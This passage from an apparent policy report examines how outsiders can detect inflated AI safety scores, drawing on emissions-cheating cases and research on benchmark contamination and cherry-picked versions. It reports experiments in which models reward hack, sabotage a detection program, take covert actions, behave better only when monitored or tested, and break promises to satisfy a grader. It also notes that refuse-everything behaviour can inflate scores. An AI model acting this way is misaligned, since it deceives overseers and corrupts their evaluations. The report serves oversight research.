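Three cars are too few to show how common a problem is, and the engineers didn't know the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions had fallen somewhat but were still much too high. The company later admitted using software that detected the laboratory test, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing the software in about 482,000 US cars.

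The cars therefore met the emission limits in the laboratory but not on the road. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have confirmed the good results. The engineers found the problem by measuring the same pollutant from the same models under conditions the manufacturer hadn't prepared for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many of its most polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with a different system. They worked with the state's regulator and randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it, leaving the rest under the old one.

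Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. At the end, the researchers sent engineers to measure pollution in both groups of factories, so they could compare true emissions as well as reported ones.

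Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is the pattern that clustering tests detect. The independent readings did not cluster there, so there was little doubt that false reporting had caused the pattern.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their actual pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Reported emissions still looked worse, because honest auditors recorded violations that others had hidden. Someone who compared only the audit reports from before and after the reform would have concluded that it had increased pollution.

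The researchers changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. It still gives reason for concern about Illinois's AI law, which forbids a developer to tie an auditor's fee to the audit's result but lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The auditor may still worry that an unfavorable result will keep it from being hired the next year.

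### Air quality on days without monitoring

Many American air-quality monitors collect a sample only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite measurements to track pollution on the other five days. Because a six-day cycle lands on each day of the week equally often, differences in weekday traffic cannot explain a gap between monitored and unmonitored days.

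The satellites detected about 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The difference was larger when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the federal standard. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests some helped coordinate the reductions.

Unlike the false readings in Gujarat, the monitors' readings could be accurate, because people did pollute less on monitored days. But if the air is 1.6% cleaner on one day in six and no different on the rest, the average improvement is only about 0.3%. It is smaller still if factories merely moved some of their work to the next day. Similarly, a safety test can accurately record good behaviour that a model shows mainly in tests.

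The road tests showed a very large difference with only three cars, while Zou needed years of satellite data to find a difference of 1.6%. An AI evaluator who compares a few dozen conversations might discover behaviour as extreme as Volkswagen's, but would almost certainly miss a difference as small as the one Zou found.

### What a study of an AI mandate would need

Suppose an independent evaluator tests whether models give harmful help with biological weapons, both before and after a mandate takes effect. It tests models from developers the mandate covers and from developers it doesn't, and compares its results with the covered developers' own reports.

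| Share of harmful answers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by covered developers | 20% | 2% | −18 points |
| Measured independently, covered developers | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
| Measured independently, other developers | 22% | 16% | −6 points |

The developers report an improvement of 18 points, but the independent measurements show only 12. Models from the other developers improved by 6 points, so 6 of those 12 would probably have happened without the mandate. Only the remaining 6 are a plausible effect of the mandate. Without the third row, the evaluator would have credited the mandate with 12 points. Without the second and third rows, the evaluator would have credited it with all 18.

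Even these 6 points might come from blanket refusal. The evaluator would need a matching series on harmless medical questions to find out.

A good comparison group will be hard to find. The American laws and the EU's rules cover many of the same companies, and a company that changes a model to satisfy California will probably use the same model in Texas. Smaller developers are not subject to the main duties, but they may have weaker models and smaller safety teams. They may also copy the larger companies' methods, which would make the mandate look less effective than it was.

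The evaluator could instead compare different behaviours of the same model. The American laws concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a model's handling of requests about weapons should improve more than, say, its advice to people with eating disorders. But Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that developers will move effort away from behaviours that no one rewards. If the advice got worse as a result, the comparison would exaggerate the mandate's benefit.

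The series also has to begin well before the mandate. The gap in American earnings had been shrinking for years before Sarbanes-Oxley, and anyone who simply compared the years before and after 2002 would have attributed the whole decline to the Act. Several measurements before an AI mandate would reveal such a trend. Developers may also respond when a legislature passes a law, long before it takes effect. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028, so a series that starts in 2027 may already include developers' responses to the law.

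An evaluator could also retest old models to fill in data for years that nobody measured at the time. But developers regularly withdraw old models, so a regulator that wants a baseline should ask them to preserve the versions they released before the mandate.

Someone other than the developer must measure the outcome, and the developer should not know exactly when or how. Zou's results are a reason to avoid a published testing calendar. A regulator with few developers to study could adapt the Gujarat experiment by randomly choosing which results to check, rather than which companies. If a developer reports 40 evaluations and has misreported 4, repeating 8 at random gives about a 61% chance of including at least one of the 4. The regulator could also announce beforehand that only a randomly chosen half of the evaluations may be checked, then secretly repeat some from both halves. If reported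 and repeated scores agreed more closely in the announced half, the threat of a check would be the likely reason.

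## Published AI scores: what outsiders can infer from the numbers

An outsider who doubts a developer's safety results usually has little evidence except published scores, because developers rarely release their training data or the results they decided not to report. Accounting researchers faced a similar problem when estimating normal accruals, and AI researchers have since built a few similar tests. Some predict what a model should score and look for scores that are too high. Others compare a model's scores on questions the developer could have seen with its scores on questions the developer couldn't have seen. Most of this work concerns capability in mathematics, programming and similar tasks, and only a little concerns safety.

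### Benchmarks that developers report

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers choose which benchmarks to report when they release a model, so they have a reason to train for those and ignore the rest. If they inflate their scores, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they report than on the others.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested this with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They first needed a common scale, because 60% on a hard benchmark may show more ability than 90% on an easy one. Their formula is

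expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale needs a fixed point, so they set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, which gives expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

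To look for inflated scores, researchers labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight large developers had ever published a result on it. Unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so they limited both groups to benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which left 9 reported and 10 unreported. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group and took the difference. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, then repeated the calculation with each of the others in that role.

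On average, models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks. The best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so this gap equals roughly two and a half months of progress. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

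The gap could still be real. The average p-value implies that random groupings typically differ by about 0.10 to 0.16 units, so the true gap would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The ten best models in the data were all within about 0.2 units of each other, so inflating a reported score by that much would be enough to move a model from tenth place to first. If developers had inflated their scores by that amount, the test would have had at best an even chance of detecting it.

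Other features of the test also make inflation harder to detect. It averages over all developers, so if one in eight inflated its scores by 0.8 units and the rest by nothing, the average gap would be only 0.1. Ho and colleagues also left out systems heavily tuned for a single benchmark, with good reason, since these would distort the capability scale. But those systems are the most likely to have inflated scores, so the result is little evidence about the worst cases. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work, and two of its researchers are among the authors.

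A significant gap would not have proved manipulation either. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code. Such effort would benefit programmers who use Claude, so a high score on a reported skill can be accurate. The formula explains 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, far more than the Jones model does for accruals. But a better formula only reduces the unexplained variation without identifying its cause.

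### A jump after the questions appear

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the date a test became public to look for signs that models trained on its questions. AIME is an American mathematics competition with new questions every year. Only models released after the 2025 questions appeared could have trained on them. MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems, was public before any of the compared models came out. If later models trained on the AIME questions, their AIME scores should be higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict.

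The researchers worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 92% has 2.44. They expected both scores to follow S-shaped curves as developers use more computing power in training, in which case the two sets of log-odds should lie roughly on a straight line. Their regression is

log-odds of AIME 2025 score = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 score + γ × (1 if released after 6 February 2025, otherwise 0)

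The coefficient γ, which measures the jump, was positive but not significant (p = 0.15) among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores. Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, though they can't rule out a modest effect.

A p-value of 0.15 means the estimated jump was about 1.4 times its standard error. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true jump would need to be 2.8 times the standard error, or about double the estimate. If the standard error were 0.2 in log-odds, the estimated jump would raise a score from 50% to 57%, but the test would reliably detect only jumps to 64% or more.

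The comparison can also mislead in either direction. Zhang and colleagues found that the mathematics scores attainable with a given amount of computing kept rising over time, while those on most other tasks were fairly stable. If newer training methods help more with hard competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500, γ would be positive even if no model had seen the questions. But if developers of newer models had trained more on MATH-500, the scores it predicts for the competition problems would be too high, which would hide a real jump.

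Sometimes a score is so far above those of similar models that it stands out without a regression. The same paper mentions a small model named Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which someone built on one of Meta's open models. It scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks and 48% on hard mathematics, while the next-best models with the same base reached only 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but they point out that several groups usually reproduce a broadly useful improvement, whereas an isolated spike may come from overfitting to one benchmark or from leaked questions. Comparing models that share a base resembles performance matching in accounting, and it probably works better here because the models have more in common. Outsiders can't do this for most large commercial models because their developers keep the base models private.

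### Public and private questions

A benchmark's creators can publish some of its questions and keep the rest secret. If a developer trains a model on the public questions, it should score higher on them than on the secret ones.

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 1,000 tasks into equal public and private halves. The tasks test whether a model can use outside tools such as search engines and databases. Most of the 20 models did better on the public half. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points and varied by developer.

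| Developer or group | Average advantage on public tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points |
| Google | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | +4.8 points |
| Open-source models | +3.8 points |

For a model that passes 70% of tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so an advantage of 8 or 9 points would be surprising for one model. But the 20 models' results are not independent, because all of them took the same two halves. If the public half happened to contain slightly easier tasks, every model would do better on it, and a single random split can easily produce a difference of a few points.

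An easier public half doesn't readily explain why the advantage was larger for OpenAI's models than for the others. Training on the public tasks might explain it, but so might differences in how each company's models connect to the tools, or public tasks that happened to suit OpenAI's models. Bandi and colleagues had few models and groups of unequal size, so they treat the pattern as a reason for an audit, not as evidence of contamination (test questions ending up in training data). One check would be to run models whose training ended before the public tasks came out. If those models had the same advantage, training on the public tasks could not be the cause.

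*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) found the opposite pattern. The benchmark has 30 public and 112 private questions about Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government pays for. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and only 7 scored higher on the public ones.

This doesn't show that the models had never seen the public questions. Those questions may be harder, and exposure may have raised scores that would otherwise have been even lower. The public set has proportionally more questions on billing, where models do badly, and fewer on immunisation, where they do well. Based on the average scores in each subject, this mix accounts for only about 1 of the 3.8 points, so any remaining difference in difficulty must lie within subjects. Epstein concludes only that the public questions are not easier for the models,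 and says that a real contamination test would need further safeguards, such as a canary string. This is a unique piece of text that the creators put in the test so that they can later check whether a model has learned it.

If a model has internet access during a private test, the questions and answers have to be kept offline as well as out of the training data. According to the US standards agency NIST, the company Scale AI caught models using search tools to find benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

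### New prompts for an old safety test

The closest comparison of this kind for safety is *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026). It used AI models to rewrite every prompt in AIR-BENCH 2024, a public test of whether models refuse harmful requests. It then gave the old and new prompts to 14 models and used the same AI judge to grade the answers. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. On English prompts, the models scored 0.06 lower on average on the new version, but the size of the change varied widely.

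| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

Training on the public prompts could explain a drop of 0.20. But the researchers wrote the new prompts to be more realistic, and half of them begin with an appeal to authority meant to talk the model into complying. The drop may therefore show that DeepSeek's model is easier to persuade.

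Llama 3 8B helps to separate these explanations. Meta released it in April 2024, about three months before AIR-BENCH 2024 appeared, so it can't have been trained on the published test, yet its score fell by 0.09. The new prompts are evidently harder for some models. That leaves about 0.1 of the drop for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 unexplained, and one older model is weak evidence for how much of it came from contamination.

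GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions because their developers' moderation systems blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore measure the moderation systems, and would be the same whether or not the models had improved.

### The best of 27 versions

A developer can also raise its score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. In the best-known example, Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a second-place score of 1417 for its Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. The downloadable version ranked about thirtieth once the leaderboard added it. Although Meta had described the tested version as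 experimental, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

Soon afterwards, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard before the release. The leaderboard allowed private testing, and its operators disputed parts of the paper. Even if all 27 scores were accurate, readers who saw only the best one would get the wrong impression.

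Some of the resulting advantage is luck. Suppose a developer has 27 versions that would each refuse 80% of harmful requests in the long run. On a test of 500 prompts, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about two standard deviations above the average, so the developer can expect to report almost 84% without having improved anything. If the developer tested the winning version again on new prompts, the score would usually fall back to about 80%.

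If the versions really differ in safety, choosing the safest is ordinary good practice, provided the developer releases that one. The developer can remove the effect of luck on the score by testing the chosen version again and publishing the new result, along with the number of versions it tried. Outsiders can't work out that number from the final score alone. In the Llama 4 case, people could compare the two versions because Meta had released one and the leaderboard tested it.

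### Adjusting for general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. For example, a model that knows more will repeat fewer popular myths, so it will score higher on a truthfulness test even if its developer did no safety work.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that general capability explained most of the differences between models' scores on many safety benchmarks. The paper reduced scores on many capability benchmarks to the single dimension along which models differ most, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Its title is its term for presenting capability improvements as safety advances.

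More recent studies suggest that the relationship between safety and capability scores depends heavily on the test. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone models are to unsafe actions, the correlation between safety and general quality was only about 0.10. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety scores of about 20 models with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found a wide range of correlations. The models' ability to tell safe from unsafe records of AI agents' actions had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. In fictional scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 with the two knowledge tests combined).

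Anyone adjusting for capability therefore has to estimate the relationship between capability and score separately for each safety test. The adjustment shows only whether a score is higher than one would expect from a model of that ability. If better general understanding makes a model refuse more harmful requests, its users are still safer, so a regulator assessing the risk should look at the unadjusted rate.

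Wang and colleagues also found a scoring rule that rewards indiscriminate caution. R-Judge, the test with records of agents' actions, scores models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69. That is higher than 5 of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A model that refuses everything poses the same problem, and adjusting scores for capability would not reveal it.

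### A regression for safety scores

These methods could be combined into a rough counterpart of the Jones model. No one appears to have tested such a model on developers' safety reports, so what follows is a proposal. For a given safety test, the regression would be

log-odds of score = a + b × capability + c × log-odds of score on a related safety test + remainder

Outsiders could measure capability with a scale like the one Ho and colleagues built. The related test should be one that developers don't report but that measures similar behaviour. Some evidence suggests that a related test would help. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, though with only 19 models the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

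An independent evaluator should supply the scores used to estimate a, b and c, so that inflation common to all developers isn't treated as normal. It should test every model under the same conditions, including which filters are on. The regression leaves out the release date because including it would account for general progress in safety training but also hide any contamination that had gradually spread to every developer.

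Suppose the estimates are a = 0.09, b = 0.30 and c = 0.50. A new model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 75% on the related test, which has log-odds of 1.10. Its predicted log-odds are

0.09 + 0.30 × 2.5 + 0.50 × 1.10 = 1.39

or a score of 80%. Its developer reports that the model refused 92% of harmful requests, which has log-odds of 2.44. The remainder is 1.05.

If the remainders for honestly reported scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, about 95% of models with this prediction should score between 55% and 93%, so the reported 92% is just inside that range. About 4% of honestly reported scores would be at least this far above their prediction, so there is a 46% chance that at least one of 15 honest developers would report such a score. The regression is a reasonable way to decide which models to check first, but it can't show that anyone manipulated a score.

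The evaluator then tests the model on 500 new prompts that the developer has never seen. This splits the suspicious difference in two:

reported − predicted = (reported − held-out) + (held-out − predicted)

If the model scores 81% on the new prompts, the 12 points divide into 11 and 1. Assuming the developer also used 500 prompts, the 11-point drop is about five times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance. The developer may have adjusted the score by training on the test prompts, dropping the difficult ones or reporting the version that happened to score highest. But the new prompts may also be harder, as some in *AIR-BENCH Live* were. To check, the evaluator could give both sets to several older models that could not have trained on either. If each model scores about the same on both, the sets are about equally difficult.

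If the model scores 91% on the new prompts, 1 of the 12 points is the drop from its reported score, and the other 11 are the gap between its new score and the regression's prediction. The reported score holds up, and the regression was wrong about this model. Its developer may have found a better way to train it, which would be a repair. The model may also recognise tests or refuse almost everything, so the evaluator should also count its refusals of harmless requests.

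| Held-out score | Refusals of harmless requests | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | No change | Score adjustment, or harder new prompts |
| 91% | Many more | Metric-driven behaviour change |
| 91% | No change | Repair, or test-conditional behaviour |

Most of the evidence in this example comes from the held-out test, so an evaluator that can run one on every model hardly needs the regression. However, a test with 500 old and 500 new prompts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points, so a developer that inflated its score by 2 or 3 points would probably not be caught.

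### Too few models, changing tests and perfect scores

Small samples can produce convincing patterns by chance. In their first seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures, which suggested that models had to trade one kind of safety for the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. When they compared safety scores with success at ordinary tasks, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models.

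Published scores also rarely come with a measure of uncertainty. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on simple pass or fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. The problem extends beyond safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a developer publishes the number of prompts along with the score, outsiders can at least roughly estimate the error.

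Scores can change a good deal when only the test has changed. Epstein converted nine questions in *AusClinBench* to multiple choice after noticing that the scoring marked correct answers wrong if the model worded them differently. Every model's score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points. In *MCP-Atlas*, replacing one AI judge with another changed a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Either change could be made in good faith and still shift scores by more than the inflation an outsider is looking for.

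Capability scores are also an imperfect guide to how developers report on safety. A developer normally wants a high score in mathematics, but if it has to show that its model can't help build a weapon, it wants a low score on the test of that ability. On such safety tests, outsiders should look for scores that are lower than the model's general ability would predict. If a model that is excellent at programming does badly on a hacking test, its developer may not have tried very hard to draw out the model's abilities.

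Scores near the top of the scale carry little information. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores were too close to separate them well. Log-odds make this worse because they stretch the ends of the scale. On a 500-prompt safety test, a rise from 98% to 99% means five fewer harmful answers. In the regression, that counts the same as a rise from 80% to 89%, which means about 45 fewer. A model that gives no harmful answers to 500 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

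## Controlled experiments in which the true behaviour is known

Outsiders who read a published score don't know what the developer changed to get it. In a controlled experiment, researchers make the change themselves. They can teach one copy of a model to cheat, leave another alone, and check whether a proposed warning sign identifies the cheating one, much as accounting researchers did with planted accruals.

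In some of the experiments below, the researchers planted the bad behaviour. In others, they only held back a better measurement of it, such as extra software tests, so they may not have known the whole truth. None of the experiments involved a developer responding to a law.

### Good behaviour in chats, bad behaviour at work

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward for a task without doing it. They told models how to cheat at programming tasks, then trained them in real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its Claude models. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught them. When the researchers asked the main model to write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials, according to Hochberg's summary.

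The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training based on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of both chats and agentic tasks before such training, and in 0% of chats and 14% of agentic tasks afterwards. A developer that tests it on 900 chats and 100 agentic tasks will report that the overall rate of misbehaviour fell from 20% to 1.4%. A company that uses the model only as an agent will still see it misbehave in 14% of tasks.

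The improvement in chats may be real, so this is a partial repair. It also needn't be test-conditional behaviour, because a model can treat a chat differently from a long coding task without recognising either as a test. The comparison can distinguish a broad repair from one confined to the situations used in training. An outside evaluator could make the same comparison on a released model by running it on both kinds of task. The 12% and the 70% are weak evidence about ordinary models, though, because the researchers had told these models how to cheat.

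Other fixes worked better. Penalising the cheating itself with a classifier prevented both the cheating and the wider misbehaviour, although Hochberg notes that these cheats were blatant and easy to detect. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with malice. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

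### Misbehaviour that needs the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether fixes like these remove misbehaviour or leave it to appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then gave the model prompts unrelated to food. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard versions, such as a remark about being bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

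The same pattern appeared with computer code. Earlier research had shown that a model trained to write insecure code can become hostile or dishonest in unrelated conversations. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers like code.

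Training on good examples afterwards was much more effective and removed most of the misbehaviour. The researchers first trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue. Few tests would find this remaining misbehaviour. An evaluator who knew the right cue and collected 100 answers would see no misaligned answer about two thirds of the time, and would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

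In a related experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that mention, so the cue alone doesn't seem to cause the misalignment.

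These experiments can distinguish a full repair from one that works only when the cue is absent, but the researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data. An outside evaluator would need to see that data or guess the cues. Dubiński and colleagues call their small-scale training a toy setting, and data this bad would rarely make up 20% of a developer's real training data.

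### Training against covert actions

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train deceptive behaviour out of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They taught the models written rules against covert actions and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. They then measured covert actions, which include lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules and deliberately underperforming in tests. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* gives the results from 26 test set-ups with more than 180 environments.

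| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The training also made the models' written reasoning more explicit about suspecting a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from this reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the models suspecting a test.

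How much of it could be? If u is the share of runs in which the model doesn't suspect a test, then

covert rate = u × (rate when unsuspecting) + (1 − u) × (rate when suspicious)

In the extreme case, o3 never acts covertly when it suspects a test, and the training changes only how often it suspects one. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13.0% to 0.4%, the share of runs without suspicion, u, would then have to fall by 97%, for example from half of all runs to 1.5%. If the trained model still showed no suspicion in a quarter of its runs, awareness alone could not have lowered the rate below about 3%, and the rest of the fall would need another explanation.

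This calculation covers only the suspicions that a model writes down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models whose internal activity partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. The strength of this signal was only weakly related to whether a model mentioned being tested (correlations below 0.19), so a model may respond to a test without mentioning it.

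*OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations* reports that the training reduced deception on realistic chat data from 31.4% to 14.2%. That is a fall of 55%, compared with 97% for o3 in the main tests. The two sets of tests measure different things, and the chats may have been harder. But the improvement would also be smaller in realistic conditions if the training made models behave better mainly when they recognise a test.

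The experiment can show that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, but only someone who can read and edit the model's reasoning can repeat it. The experiment used commercial models, so model size doesn't much limit how widely the findings apply. The artificial test scenarios are a bigger limitation.

### A model built to behave better when watched

Developers can produce test-conditional behaviour without rewarding it. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, started with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They trained it to care about helping as many people as possible and taught it how companies monitor AI systems, without showing it examples of a model behaving differently when unwatched. They then rewarded it for following business rules that made it less helpful, such as recommending a paid plan to customers who needed only the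 free one. All of these training sessions were monitored, so a model that followed the rules only when watched would have received the same reward as one that always followed them.

Before the last stage of training, the model's rate of following the rules was 1 to 18 percentage points higher when it was monitored than when it was not, depending on the task. After that stage, the difference was 43 to 95 points. A developer that looked only at monitored sessions would have seen compliance rise and concluded that the training had worked.

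After the same training, a control model without the implanted goals showed no such difference in two of the three tasks and some difference in the third, so the implanted goals were mostly responsible. The result replicated fully on one other model and partly on a second, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. The researchers also worded the requests to bring out the motive they wanted to study. The experiment shows that ordinary rewards can strengthen test-conditional behaviour, but not how often they do.

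An evaluator can measure the difference between monitored and unmonitored behaviour without access to the model's weights, and only needs to control what the model can learn about monitoring. But the difference can be misleading. Before the last stage of training, the control model followed the sales rules in 47% of monitored sessions and 12% of unmonitored ones, a bigger gap than the specially built model had at that point. According to an AI judge that read the control model's reasoning, the model mostly complied because the policy told it to, not to protect itself from being shut down.

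### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another approach is to change what the model believes the test rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with two copies of the same OpenAI model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on invented documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

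| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke the promise if the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that had learned to keep promises would keep them regardless of what it believed about the grader. The late version would have looked honest in any test where it expected honesty to be rewarded. The difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents seem to have made both copies think more about honesty.

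Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They also applied it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to a version of it trained to reward hack. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 points in the unmodified model and 86 points in the version trained to reward hack.

The method can separate a repair from good behaviour that depends on what the model predicts a grader will reward. But an evaluator needs permission to train copies of the model, and comparing stages of training also requires access to the developer's unreleased versions. The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe the o3 that the public used.

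### Low monitor scores in 266 training runs

A developer may also rely on a monitor's score to decide whether training has worked. Hochberg tested how well this works using published results from Taufeeque and colleagues, who had trained models to write code, rewarding them for passing a visible test and holding back further tests. The training also penalised output that was flagged as deceptive by a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity.

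Hochberg compared the share of answers that passed the visible test with the share that passed all the tests. If a model passes the visible test 80% of the time and all the tests 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. A large gap means the visible score is a poor guide to code quality, but it doesn't prove cheating, because code written without cheating can also fail the extra tests.

The main analysis covers 266 runs with two small open models. Runs passed the first screen if their average probe score was 0.1 or less. To pass the second, they also had to score 0.1 or less when the same probe was applied to the same output using a frozen copy of the original model.

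| Runs | Number | Gap above 10 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 266 | 150 | 56% |
| Passed the first screen | 119 | 75 | 63% |
| Passed both | 67 | 33 | 49% |

A run that passed the first screen was slightly more likely to have a large gap than a run picked at random. Even after both checks, about half the remaining runs had a large gap.

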